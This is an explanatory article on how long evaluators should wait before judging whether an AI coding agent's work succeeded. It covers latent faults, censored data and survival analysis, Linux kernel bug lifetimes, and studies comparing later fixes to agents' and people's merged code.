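# How long to wait before judging whether an AI agent's work succeeded

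## What does it mean to judge work too early?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It writes and runs code, looks things up or operates other software, and then hands in a result. People usually judge code with automated tests, which run it and compare its output with the expected output, and sometimes a human reviewer checks it too. They usually judge advice or research by the user's rating. These judgements tend to come within minutes or hours, but some faults take weeks or months to show.

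Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow page in its billing system. The agent adds a cache, which stores recent results so the program doesn't have to compute them again. On the 10th of the month, it proposes the change in a pull request. Every test passes, a reviewer merges the change into the shared code, and the page loads faster. On the 31st, the month-end job corrects several hundred customer balances directly in the database without updating the cache. It then writes invoices using the old balances in the cache. The company finds out when customers complain.

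The verdict on the 10th was a check-time pass, meaning that the work was judged favourably when it was handed in. The fault was already in the code that day, which makes it a latent failure, one that is present at the check but becomes visible only later. The wrong invoices are deferred harm, which is damage to a user or a third party after the verdict. Programmers would also call this a regression, because month-end invoicing worked before the change and stopped working after it.

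The verification horizon is the time between the end of a piece of work and the verdict on whether it succeeded. In the billing case it was perhaps an hour. With a horizon of thirty days, the company would have recorded the same change as a failure. (The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, uses the phrase in another sense, for a reliable check that keeps receding as the models it evaluates grow stronger.)

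Evaluators who check an agent's work too early will pass work that later fails. Waiting longer introduces a different error, because other things happen to the work in the meantime and the agent may be blamed for them. Suppose the agent's cache had been fine, but a colleague rewrote the month-end job on the 20th and dropped the step that refreshes the cache. The invoices would be just as wrong, and a hurried investigator might well look no further than the agent's change.

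Misplaced blame of this kind is common in software records. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021) manually reviewed 1,880 reports that an earlier dataset had treated as bugs in OpenStack, a large open-source cloud platform. They traced 11.3% to causes outside the project's recorded changes, such as an external library or a new requirement, and found that another 29.1% were not bug reports. Yet the dataset had attributed each report to at least one earlier change. Outside causes need time to occur, so they probably matter more the longer the wait.

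Hospital statisticians face the same trade-off. *An econometric approach to aggregating multiple cardiovascular outcomes in German hospitals* compares hospitals by deaths and readmissions in the 365 days after each patient's heart treatment. A shorter period would lose information, but a longer one would reflect more of the effects of care after discharge, for which the hospital is not responsible.

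### Three clocks

Counting the wait in days makes sense only if failures arrive with the calendar, and many do not.

The billing fault could not appear until the month ended, so no amount of traffic on the 12th would have revealed it. Date and time logic is a recurring source of bugs, and *DateSAT* (2026) notes that these often escape conventional testing because the edge cases are tricky. Its example is a fault in the date library used by the PHP programming language, where equivalent conversions disagreed by one day for dates in February of the year 0.

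Other failures depend on how much the software is used. A fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 runs takes about a day on average to show up in a service that runs 10,000 times daily, but 27 years in a tool that one analyst runs each morning. Reliability engineers therefore often measure time as execution time, in processor hours or clock cycles, as *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recounts. They also write an operational profile, which describes how the intended users use the program, because the same software can be reliable under one pattern of use and unreliable under another. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) counts "incidents", each of which is one task that a user performs. To convert use into calendar time, an engineer has to know how many users the product has and how much each of them uses it.

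The last way to measure the wait is to count later changes built on the work. In *SWE-CI*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for maintaining code, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a brittle fix and a clean, extensible one may pass the same tests. The difference becomes visible when someone has to extend the code to meet new requirements. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) give agents chains of 5 to 15 dependent steps, each starting from the code the agent left in the previous step. One chain takes an interpreter for the Lua programming language from version 5.1 to version 5.5. Version 5.3 introduces a separate integer type that changes numeric results, so an interpreter that assumes a single kind of number is correct for the first two versions and then needs rework.

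Evidence of whether work succeeded accumulates much faster in some projects than in others. The project histories in *SWE-CI* average 71 consecutive commits (recorded changes) over 233 days, or roughly one every three days. But if nobody changes a script again, no later change will test how well it was written. Similarly, a month without complaints is very weak evidence that a feature works if nobody used it.

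### Faults that need no waiting

A failure that appears late may have been detectable earlier. If the reviewer had run the month-end job on a copy of the database with the date set to the 31st, the wrong invoices would have appeared in minutes instead of three weeks later.

Much of what agents miss seems to be of this kind. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes agents that test an internal routine, see it pass and stop, while the live endpoint (the address through which users reach the program) keeps the old behaviour. A single request to the live endpoint would have exposed the fault on day one. In 75.3% of the failures coded for this question, the agent either skipped the relevant check along the user's path or checked a substitute.

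Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, use an experiment to separate two kinds of fault: unchecked mistakes and code that is correct but hard to extend. They give an agent 20 requests in a row on the same code and run hidden tests after each, without telling the agent the result. When the agent has missed a mistake, the next request fails about twice as often. To a user without the hidden tests, the problem seems to appear only as the code grows, but the tests had detected it immediately. When the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents succeeded nearly as often building on their own code as on the human developers' code, with the two rates within 4 percentage points for every model tested. In that benchmark, at least, unchecked mistakes do far more damage than correct code that is hard to extend.

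Good testing also reveals failures sooner than ordinary use does. The 2016 reliability model counts a test case as more time than one ordinary incident, because testers pick the inputs most likely to cause failures, while users mostly repeat similar actions.

The remaining faults are those where the deciding information doesn't exist yet at hand-in. A reviewer can't test a Lua 5.1 interpreter against a requirement that the language's designers haven't written. A user who takes a job on an agent's advice may regret it a year later because of what happened during that year. The line between these faults and those a reviewer could catch at hand-in is blurry, since a patient enough reviewer can imagine many futures, but waiting is worthwhile mainly for the faults a reviewer couldn't catch.

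### Counting failures that have not shown yet

Suppose an agent delivers 1,000 changes that all pass their tests, but 100 of them are faulty. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume that half of the remaining hidden faults surface every 30 days. After *t* days, 100 × 2^(−*t*/30) faulty changes are still hidden, and anyone who counts every change without a visible failure as good will count these along with the 900 good ones.

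| Day | Faults shown | Faults still hidden | Share of changes counted as good that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |
| 7 | 15 | 85 | 91.4% |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 94.7% |
| 90 | 87 | 13 | 98.6% |
| 180 | 98 | 2 | 99.8% |

Waiting a week helps very little here, waiting three months provides most of the possible gain, and waiting another three months adds about one percentage point.

The halving comes from assuming that every hidden fault has the same constant chance of surfacing, about 2.3% a day. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes the same assumption in Musa's classic basic execution time model, which counts processor time instead of days. Real faults differ, so early failures alone do not show how many slow-surfacing faults remain. If 50 of the 100 faults surface with a half-life of 10 days and the other 50 with a half-life of 300 days, 20 have surfaced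 by day 7, which looks like faster progress. By day 90 only 59 have, and the share in the last column is 95.7% instead of 98.6%.

In the same example, suppose each sound change has a 1 in 5,000 chance each day of being blamed for a problem it didn't cause. About one of the 900 sound changes would be wrongly blamed by day 7, and about 16 by day 90, compared with 87 real faults.

All this assumes that somebody watches every change for the whole period. Usually the watching stops on some date, when recent work has had less time to fail. A case is censored if the watching stopped before any failure appeared, because it may still fail later. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked lines of merged code until 31 December 2025 to see when somebody edited them, though an edit is not the same as a failure. If a line was still unedited on that date,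 we know only that it lasted at least until then.

Cumulative incidence is the share of cases in which the failure has shown by a given day. In the example, it is 1.5% by day 7 and 8.75% by day 90. Censoring makes it easy to miscalculate. If the company merged 500 of its changes 90 days ago and the other 500 only 30 days ago, it has seen about 69 failures. Dividing by 1,000 gives 6.9%, which is too low for the 90-day figure because half of the changes have been out for only 30 days.

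The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains using data from cancer patients. It multiplies the survival rates of successive periods, calculating each rate only from the cases still under observation. In the first 30 days, 50 of 1,000 changes fail, so 95% survive. After that, the company can follow only the 475 older changes, and about 19 of them fail by day 90, so 96.05% survive. The product is 91.25%, which gives a failure rate of 8.75%, the correct figure. The method assumes that cases that drop out are as likely to fail later as those that stay. A team that deletes its most troublesome code before it breaks will therefore underestimate the failure rate.

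To compare two groups, researchers often use the hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other at any given moment, counting only members who have not yet had the event. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, the ratio was 0.58 for patients who received chemotherapy in addition to radiotherapy, which they interpret as a 42% lower risk of relapse at any point in time.

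Quoting a single hazard ratio assumes that the ratio stays constant, and *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* argues that it rarely does. A rival agent might also deliver 100 faulty changes in 1,000, but with faults that surface half as fast, at a half-life of 60 days. Its hazard ratio against the original agent starts at 0.5, passes 1 shortly after day 60, and is close to 2 by day 120, because more of its faults have yet to surface. An observer who stopped after two weeks would call the rival much safer, although both agents made the same number of mistakes.

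### What the verdict is for

How long anyone can afford to wait depends on what they want the verdict for.

Someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work has people waiting for it, and would often learn nothing by delaying the merge. Evidence from later changes arrives only once others build on the work, and there is little evidence from use before release. It often makes sense to give a provisional verdict, an early judgement that the company records as open to revision when later evidence arrives. The company should check more before giving that verdict if the change would be hard to undo. It can revert a cache in minutes, but recalling several hundred wrong invoices takes much longer.

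In training, the verdict becomes a reward that makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the behaviour. According to the Qwen Team's paper, a wrong solution that passes its tests reinforces wrong behaviour, and a right one that fails them penalises right behaviour. In the example, rewards given at hand-in would go to all 100 faulty changes, and rewards given at day 90 would go to 13. Random errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but a type of fault that always passes is rewarded every time.

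A training reward can in principle come late, since no customer is waiting for it, but training requires a very large number of verdicts and can't use any that haven't arrived. Outcome-based feedback rewards what the work led to, so it isn't available until the outcome is known. Trainers can get feedback immediately if it is process-based, which means rewarding how sound the work looks on examination. They can also use a surrogate, an early measurement in place of the later outcome, which is only as good as its link to that outcome.

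A company can wait longest when it is deciding whether to keep using an agent. It needs a failure rate over many pieces of work, not a verdict on each one, so censored cases still count and months-old work is useful evidence. It can also use a lagging indicator such as the rate of reverted changes, which rises only after failures have begun. But Rahman and colleagues point out that in a study with a fixed end date, a longer window can cover only work merged earlier. If the supplier has replaced the underlying model since then, a one-year failure rate describes an agent that the company no longer uses.

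## How long do faults in software stay hidden?

The example above assumed, for convenience, that half of all hidden faults surface every 30 days. Real faults can take years to surface. The largest record of their lifetimes comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and many servers. Kernel developers who fix a bug normally add a line that begins "Fixes:" and identifies the commit that introduced the bug. The bug's lifetime is the time between that commit and the fix.

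*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) covers 125,183 of these pairs, from April 2005, when the kernel moved to the version-control system git, to January 2026. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. The mean is higher because a minority of bugs lasted much longer than the rest. While 57% were gone within a year, 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The bugs that lasted more than five years therefore account for at least two-fifths of the total time that all the bugs spent in the kernel.

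The longest-lived bug, a buffer overflow in code that configures network devices, lasted 20.7 years. The git record was 20.7 years old when Qu searched it, so the bug is probably older. *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) reports 355 fixes for bugs that were already in the code when the record began.

Bug lifetimes vary a lot between parts of the kernel. Bugs in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and industrial machines, lasted 4.2 years on average, while those in graphics code lasted 1.4 years. Qu suggests that niche code gets less testing. Race conditions, which appear only when two operations coincide in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years. One memory leak, introduced by a fix for something else in August 2006, stayed until August 2025. The developer who fixed it could reproduce it by running one test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

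Qu published these figures on an investment firm's website. A peer-reviewed study found a much longer delay for security flaws. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 5.4 years between the commit that introduced a vulnerability and its repair. The study covered six long-term branches, which are older kernel versions that still receive fixes, and counted a vulnerability once for each branch that contained it. This method favours old flaws because they are likely to be in every branch, whereas a flaw that developers introduced and fixed between two branches is in none. Qu's median is therefore probably the better guide to how soon a new fault becomes apparent.

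Both studies measure the time until a fix, which includes the time spent on the repair. For kernel regressions between 2021 and 2024, *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (2024) reports a median fixing time of 12 days and a mean of 25. Including repair time makes little difference for a bug that lasted five years, but a large one when the wait is a week.

### Bugs that nobody has found

These data include only bugs that somebody found and fixed. The Kaplan–Meier method can't account for the undiscovered ones, because it needs a list of the cases still under observation. An analyst could avoid this problem by following commits instead of bugs. The commit history lists every commit from the start, so a commit without a fix so far counts as censored.

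Another problem is that the data include recent bugs only if someone found them quickly. In data from January 2026, a bug introduced in 2022 can't have lasted much more than four years. For the same reason, Corbet's counts of bugs introduced per release fall towards zero for the newest releases.

This undermines Qu's most encouraging result, which is that developers now find bugs much sooner:

| Year introduced | Bugs in the data | Share fixed within a year |
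|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 69% |

Qu warns that average lifetimes for recent years are too short, but treats the share of bugs fixed within a year as a fairer comparison and calls its rise real progress. The 0% for 2010 is an artefact of when tagging began. Any 2010 bug fixed within a year was fixed by the end of 2011, but according to Corbet, the first "Fixes:" tag in the present form dates from October 2013. LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* lists no tagged fixes for the releases of 2010. A bug from that year could therefore enter Qu's data only if it survived for nearly three years.

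The 31% for 2014 is too low for a similar reason. In July 2014, Kroah-Hartman (2014) was still circulating the patch that described the tag in the kernel's submission guide, *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) count fewer than 200 tagged commits in 2013, against 11,000 to 13,000 a year since 2019. Many quick fixes of 2014 bugs therefore probably went untagged, while slow fixes of bugs from that year were tagged because tagging had become routine by then.

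The 69% for 2022, however, is too high, because developers have yet to find that year's slow bugs. If they find about 3,000 more, the share falls to 54%, the same as for 2018. Developers may well be finding bugs faster than they used to, given how much automated testing has grown, but we can't work out how much faster from this table.

### Tracing a fault without a tag

Most projects have no tags like the kernel's, so researchers infer which commit caused a bug with the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. The algorithm first matches commits to bug reports to find the fixes. For each line that a fix removed or changed, it finds the commit that last changed that line before the fix and treats it as a possible cause. It then discards commits that can't have caused the bug, such as those made after the bug report.

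Lyu and colleagues tested six versions of the SZZ algorithm against 76,046 tagged pairs of bug-fixing and bug-introducing commits from the Linux kernel. Precision and recall were both between 0.40 and 0.60, so roughly half of the commits that SZZ identifies as introducing a bug did not, and it misses roughly half of those that did.

Some of these errors come from SZZ's design. A fix that only adds lines, such as a missing check, leaves SZZ with no old line to trace. SZZ cannot trace 17.47% of the fixes in the kernel data. In more than 13% of cases, the commit that introduced the fault and the commit that fixed it have no file in common. In one such case, a developer changed a constant that several files used and forgot to convert the units in one of them.

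The errors also distort measured lifetimes. If somebody reformatted a faulty line last month, a simple version of SZZ identifies the reformatting as the source of the bug, so a ten-year-old bug looks a month old. A comparison between two groups of authors can be reliable only if the errors affect both groups about equally.

### Dormant bugs

*An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) used the software versions that developers had listed in each bug report instead of SZZ. The study counts a bug as dormant if it was introduced in one version and nobody reported it until after the next version came out. In 20 open-source Apache systems, including the databases Cassandra and Derby, a median of 33% of the bugs introduced in a version were dormant. Most of these systems release a new version every one to several months, so a wait of roughly that length would have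 missed a third of the known bugs. The true share must be higher, because the study covers only bugs that developers had already fixed.

Chen and colleagues found that developers fixed dormant bugs faster than other bugs once they were reported (a median of 5 days, against 8), and that the people who fixed them were more experienced (748 earlier commits, against 278). They take this as a sign that dormant bugs are important, though they did not measure severity directly. The faster fixes could equally mean that experienced people work faster, and apart from the difference in experience, the effects were small. The evidence doesn't show that late bugs are more severe than others, but it gives no reason to dismiss them as trivial.

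The causes of dormant bugs and other bugs differ more clearly. The study's first author read and classified 714 reports. Among bugs in the program's logic, 25% of the dormant ones were mishandled corner cases, compared with 3.5% of the others. One dormant bug in Derby appeared when a user built indexes on a table with 18 million rows. Bugs that surfaced promptly were more often plain mistakes in implementing a function, or build problems such as a forgotten library. The failures seen in the first few weeks therefore poorly represent the kinds of fault that remain.

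### How much of the delay is failure to look?

A bug may stay hidden for years because nothing could have exposed it, or because nobody looked in the right way. In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian try to separate these two causes for 695 bugs found by Syzbot, Google's kernel fuzzer. Syzbot continuously runs the kernel on generated inputs and reports crashes.

For each bug, they recorded the date a commit introduced it and the date Syzbot found it. To work out when Syzbot could first have found it, they rebuilt earlier versions of the kernel and the fuzzer and searched for the earliest day on which that day's fuzzer triggered the bug. They checked 50 of the results by hand, and 45 were right.

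Syzbot could have found 32% of the bugs on the day they entered the kernel. Across all the bugs, the median time until Syzbot became able to find them was 100 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 531 days. Once Syzbot was able to find a bug, it typically took about two weeks to do so, or about 8 days if the bug was in the kernel's central directory. Bursey and colleagues estimate that doubling Syzbot's computing power could halve this search time.

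So most of the delay came from tests that could not have triggered the bug however often they ran, rather than from running too few tests. Much of that delay was still due to inadequate testing in a broader sense, since 31% of the bugs became reachable through improvements to the testing tools. One memory leak in a file system dated from August 2014, but Syzbot had no instructions for using that file system until September 2020. It found the leak 57 days after getting them.

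About 63% of the bugs, including those within reach from the start, needed only a better search. The remaining 37% became findable when the kernel changed. Sometimes developers fixed another bug that had been crashing the kernel first. In other cases, new code made a harmless fault harmful. For example, a joystick driver was using a pointer to memory that the kernel had already released. This usually did no damage until a commit to an unrelated file system changed what was stored there.

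A better check would have found even some of the 37%. A mistake in a USB driver had caused silent failures since February 2015. In May 2021 a developer added a warning for that kind of mistake, and Syzbot reported the bug two days later.

These are shares of bugs, and the sample leaves out bugs that were hard to reproduce, mostly race conditions. For bugs older than Syzbot, the study also counts time only from July 2017. The two-week figure in particular is probably too low for kernel bugs in general.

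### Is AI shortening the wait?

If so much of the delay comes from people not looking, better tools should shorten it. By 2026, AI systems were finding bugs that people had missed for decades. Anthropic reports that many of the vulnerabilities its model Claude Mythos Preview found are ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest is a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found a similar bug in the Linux kernel.

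AI can also catch faults before they enter the code. The announcement *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* reports that Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes, found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs taken from "Fixes:" tags, all of which human reviewers had missed. If Sashiko had reviewed those changes when developers proposed them, about half of the bugs might never have been hidden in the code.

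None of this measures whether new faults now surface sooner. The usual statistic, the average lifetime of bugs fixed in a given year, may even mislead for a time, because every 20-year-old bug that an AI system finds will raise it. Something like this may already have happened with ordinary tools. When Qu looked only at fixes made in 2025, the mean lifetime was 2.8 years instead of 2.1, which Qu attributes to old bugs being found. The 2.1 figure is itself biased low, because the record starts in April 2005 and so a fix made in 2014 can't show a lifetime of ten years or more. A proper test would compare commits from 2024 with commits from 2026 after the same length of time, which for a one-year window means waiting until the end of 2027.

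Repairs also lag behind discovery. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, as of 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed about 91% of those, and maintainers had merged 97 fixes. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the same imbalance in the kernel, where finding bugs is largely automatic but repairing them is still mostly manual. A confirmed report is enough to judge whether a piece of work succeeded, so waiting for the fix can delay the verdict well beyond what is necessary.

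### What a week, a month or a year would catch

The kernel data allow a rough answer, for faults that somebody has found and fixed:

| Wait | Kernel bugs in general | Security flaws in long-term branches |
|---|---|---|
| A week | No good figure | Under 1% |
| A month | No good figure, probably well under 24% | 1.4% |
| One release cycle (9 or 10 weeks) | About 24% | No figure |
| A year | 57% | About 11% |

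The 57% comes from Qu, and the right-hand column comes from Przymus and colleagues. The 24% comes from Corbet's figures for version 6.0 of the kernel, in which 672 of the 2,784 tagged fixes were for bugs introduced in the same cycle. We can learn very little about a one-week wait from fix dates, because the repair alone often takes longer than a week.

After the first few months, each extra month of waiting reveals fewer faults. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) fits curves to the fixes made after each of 53 releases. On average, 42% of the fixes came within 200 days of the release. After that, the total number of fixes grew roughly with the cube root of time, so doubling it takes nearly eight times as long. The total showed no sign of levelling off.

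Without a plateau, nobody knows the total number of faults, so every percentage in the table is too high by an unknown amount. If the kernel contains one undiscovered bug for every two that developers have fixed, waiting a year reveals 38% of all its bugs, rather than 57%.

It is also unclear how far these figures apply to other software. Few programs are tested and used as much as the kernel, so the same fault could stay hidden longer elsewhere. But a typical business application has fewer race conditions and supports fewer obscure devices, and many of its mistakes will show the first time a customer uses the affected feature.

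## Does agents' accepted code fail later more often than people's?

The kernel figures describe code that people wrote. Since 2025, agents have opened enough pull requests in public projects for researchers to track the merged code and compare it with people's. Developers seem to correct agents' code about 1.5 times as often as people's, but they don't change it more often overall and may change it less. Both findings depend heavily on how the researchers measured them.

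### Changed, fixed or reverted

A project's history doesn't record failures, so researchers have used three other events as signs of failure: somebody changed the code again, described a later change as a fix, or reverted the original change.

Most changes are unrelated to faults, because developers also edit sound code to add features or tidy it up. In one project that Rahman and colleagues examined, a commit changed 128 lines written by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. The commit only restyled the code to get an automated workflow to pass, but its message began with "fix:", so a keyword-based classifier counts it as a bug fix.

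Fixes are more direct evidence of failure, but somebody has to notice a fault before fixing it, so a heavily used project will record more fixes than a neglected one with the same faults. Reverts are the clearest sign of trouble, but developers often patch a fault instead of removing the whole change, and they sometimes revert sound work, for instance to postpone a feature.

Some failures leave none of these traces. Suppose the company with the faulty billing cache fixes the problem by making the month-end job refresh the cache. That fix is in a different file and leaves the agent's code unchanged, so the four studies below that follow individual changes would all count the cache as a success. The kernel's fixes showed that such cases are not rare. These studies therefore probably underestimate failure rates, and their comparison of agents with people is sound only if they miss about the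 same share of failures for both.

### Fixes in the first month

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests for 30 days. Their data came from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests, and covered five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They counted a later pull request as a possible fix if it had a fix label, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within that period. Under this loose rule, 22.9% of agents' merges had a possible fix.

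A language model then read each pair and judged whether the later pull request fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. About four-fifths of the flagged merges had no such fix. In spot checks, a human annotator agreed with 90% of the fixes the model accepted.

By day 30, the cumulative incidence of verified fixes was 4.5% for agents' merges and 2.6% for people's. Projects differ in how readily they fix things, so the researchers also compared agents with people within each repository and pooled the results. The odds of a fix (the share fixed divided by the share not fixed) were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Because fixes are rare, the ratio of the rates would be nearly the same.

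Half of these fixes came within the first week. But the total covers only 30 days, so it leaves out faults that take longer to find and fix, like most of those in the kernel.

The true gap may be smaller than 1.62 because the researchers searched for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev. That dataset collects agents' pull requests in bulk but has only a sample of people's (5,044 merged ones from hundreds of popular projects over six months), so the study misses any fix by a person outside that sample. People made 89% of the fixes found for people's merges, while the agent that wrote the code made 70% of those found for agents' merges. The study therefore probably misses a larger share of the fixes to people's code.

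Rahman and colleagues used complete commit histories and found that people made roughly three-quarters or more of all follow-up pull requests to agents' code within 30 days. Their figures include every kind of change, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the suspicion that many human fixes are missing.

### Reverts within 90 days

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) also used AIDev and followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. For each one, Kraishan retrieved the later commits to the file it had changed most and searched the commit messages for signs of a revert.

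| Author | Share with a revert within 90 days | Odds ratio against people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| People | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would explain.

These rates look too high. It would be odd for developers to revert 11.5% of people's pull requests within 90 days when only 2.6% needed a verified fix in the first month. The rates are probably high because the method counts any revert in the same file, even of somebody else's change, which adds more reverts for files that many people work on. Most of the Codex pull requests also came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, so the low figure for Codex may be partly due to those projects.

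Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to that file for every 100 lines in the pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but the gap mostly reflects the size of the pull requests. A typical Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and a typical human one 52, so both medians work out at two or three later commits per pull request. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own data, within repositories only, no agent differed from people.

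Kraishan's results are a good reason not to treat all agents as one group, but they don't establish whose code fails least.

### Corrections over a year

Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) is the longest study of corrections. They tracked every line that developers merged into 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, they identified the first later commit that changed or deleted it, and classified that commit's purpose using fixed rules, with a language model for the unclear cases. The classifier agreed almost perfectly with one author's hand labels on 100 commits.

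At the end, 75.8% of agents' lines were untouched, against 65.6% of people's, but the agents' lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. Once Xia and Miller allowed for this and compared lines within the same repository, they found no clear difference in the rate at which lines were changed (hazard ratio for any change 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45).

The ratio for corrective changes was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12), so developers corrected agents' lines 49% more often than people's at any given moment. Bug fixes accounted for most of this. By day 180, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The ratio for reverts was 1.42, but its interval (0.57 to 3.54) is too wide to show whose lines were reverted more often.

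Once somebody rewrites a line for a new feature, the original line can't be corrected, so frequent rewriting could hide faults. Xia and Miller checked for this by treating the different reasons for a change as competing events, and the ratio for corrective changes was almost the same, at 1.46.

The "49% more" estimate is still uncertain, because its interval only just excludes 1. Each line is also counted separately, so one fix that rewrites 200 lines counts as much as 200 one-line fixes. On the other hand, some of the code that Xia and Miller classed as human must contain unmarked AI help, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

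The difference between agents and people also varied greatly from project to project. It was larger where developers merged more pull requests without review. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, the rate at which agents' lines changed, relative to people's, was about 6% higher. But together, the project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

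### A study that found the opposite

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tests the worry that agents' code is "disposable". The researchers drew this worry from a report by the company GitClear, which found that, as AI assistants spread, developers were rewriting a growing share of new code within two weeks.

Researchers followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025, and recorded when somebody first changed each line for any reason. Developers changed agents' lines later than people's, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93). By then, they had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's.

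In the first 14 days there was almost no gap, with a ratio of 1.01. The ratio fell to 0.85 from then until day 90, and to 0.65 after that. Judging the code after two weeks, as GitClear's measure does, would have shown almost no difference.

The ratio of 0.83 weights every pull request equally. Weighting every line equally lets a few enormous pull requests dominate and gives a ratio of 0.91, with an interval (0.69 to 1.20) that includes 1. Timing is another weakness, because developers merged most of the work from Copilot and Codex in June and July 2025, about two months later than the typical human pull request. When the researchers compared only code from the same repository and month, the combined ratio for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code rose from 0.76 to 0.96, but few repositories had enough agent and human code in the same month to make this precise.

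Developers could change agents' code less often and still correct it more often. Xia and Miller found a pattern like this, in which bug fixes made up a larger share of the changes to agents' code, and feature work and refactoring a smaller share. Rahman and colleagues found only a slightly larger share of corrections, with 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code being corrective, against 32.5% for people's code. If developers change agents' code at 0.83 times the human rate, those shares imply that they correct it at roughly 0.9 times the human rate. This calculation is crude because it combines a rate for lines with a share of commits, but the result is well below 1.49.

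### One comparison made 88 ways

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues returned to the same code to find out how far the verdict depends on the method. They ran 88 versions of the comparison, half of them for Devin and half for the other four agents, which developers supervise more closely. The versions differed in:

- how they followed a line through later commits
- which files they included
- whether they counted lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
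- whether renaming or reformatting counted as a change
- whether they compared code within each repository or across all of them.

The full set of results is called a specification curve. A finding that holds across most of the curve doesn't depend on one debatable choice.

| | Changed later than people's code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
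| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

Some of the choices in published studies are simply bad. If researchers track a line of code by its line number, inserting a line above it looks like a change. This method recorded about twice as many changes as tracking the line itself, and in a manual check only 36% of them were real. Including bundled third-party files also inflates the rate of change for people's code, because nearly all of these files were in people's pull requests and projects regenerate them wholesale. Developers appeared to have changed 46.5% of people's lines when these files were included and 25.0% when they were excluded.

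How the researchers handled uncertainty affected the results most for Devin. One commit can change thousands of lines, so lines from the same project aren't independent evidence. When the researchers treated them as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses across repositories indicated that developers changed Devin's code sooner than people's. When they allowed for the dependence, as in the table above, only 3 did. They then shuffled the labels at random, so that any pull request might count as Devin's, and the analyses gave that result about as often.

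Pooling different projects can mislead in the same way. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Popescu and colleagues that checked code after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that people's lines lasted longer than every agent's. When Rahman's team tried a similar comparison on their own data, 92% of people's lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 77% of Cursor's and 96% of Copilot's. But when they compared code within the same repositories, the only difference was that Copilot's code lasted longer than people's.

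### What a longer window changed

At first sight, waiting longer reversed the result for Devin. The main analysis followed every pull request for at least five months and found a hazard ratio of 0.90 across repositories when each line counted once, meaning Devin's code was slightly more durable than people's. With a minimum of eight months, the ratio rose to 1.70, meaning Devin's code was much less durable.

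The ratio changed almost entirely because requiring eight months excluded the 142 Devin pull requests that developers had merged most recently, not because of the longer wait itself. These pull requests contained 62% of Devin's lines. One of them added 36,537 lines, of which developers later changed only 4.8%. When the researchers excluded the same 142 pull requests but followed the others for only 150 days, the ratio was 1.72, nearly the same as with the longer wait.

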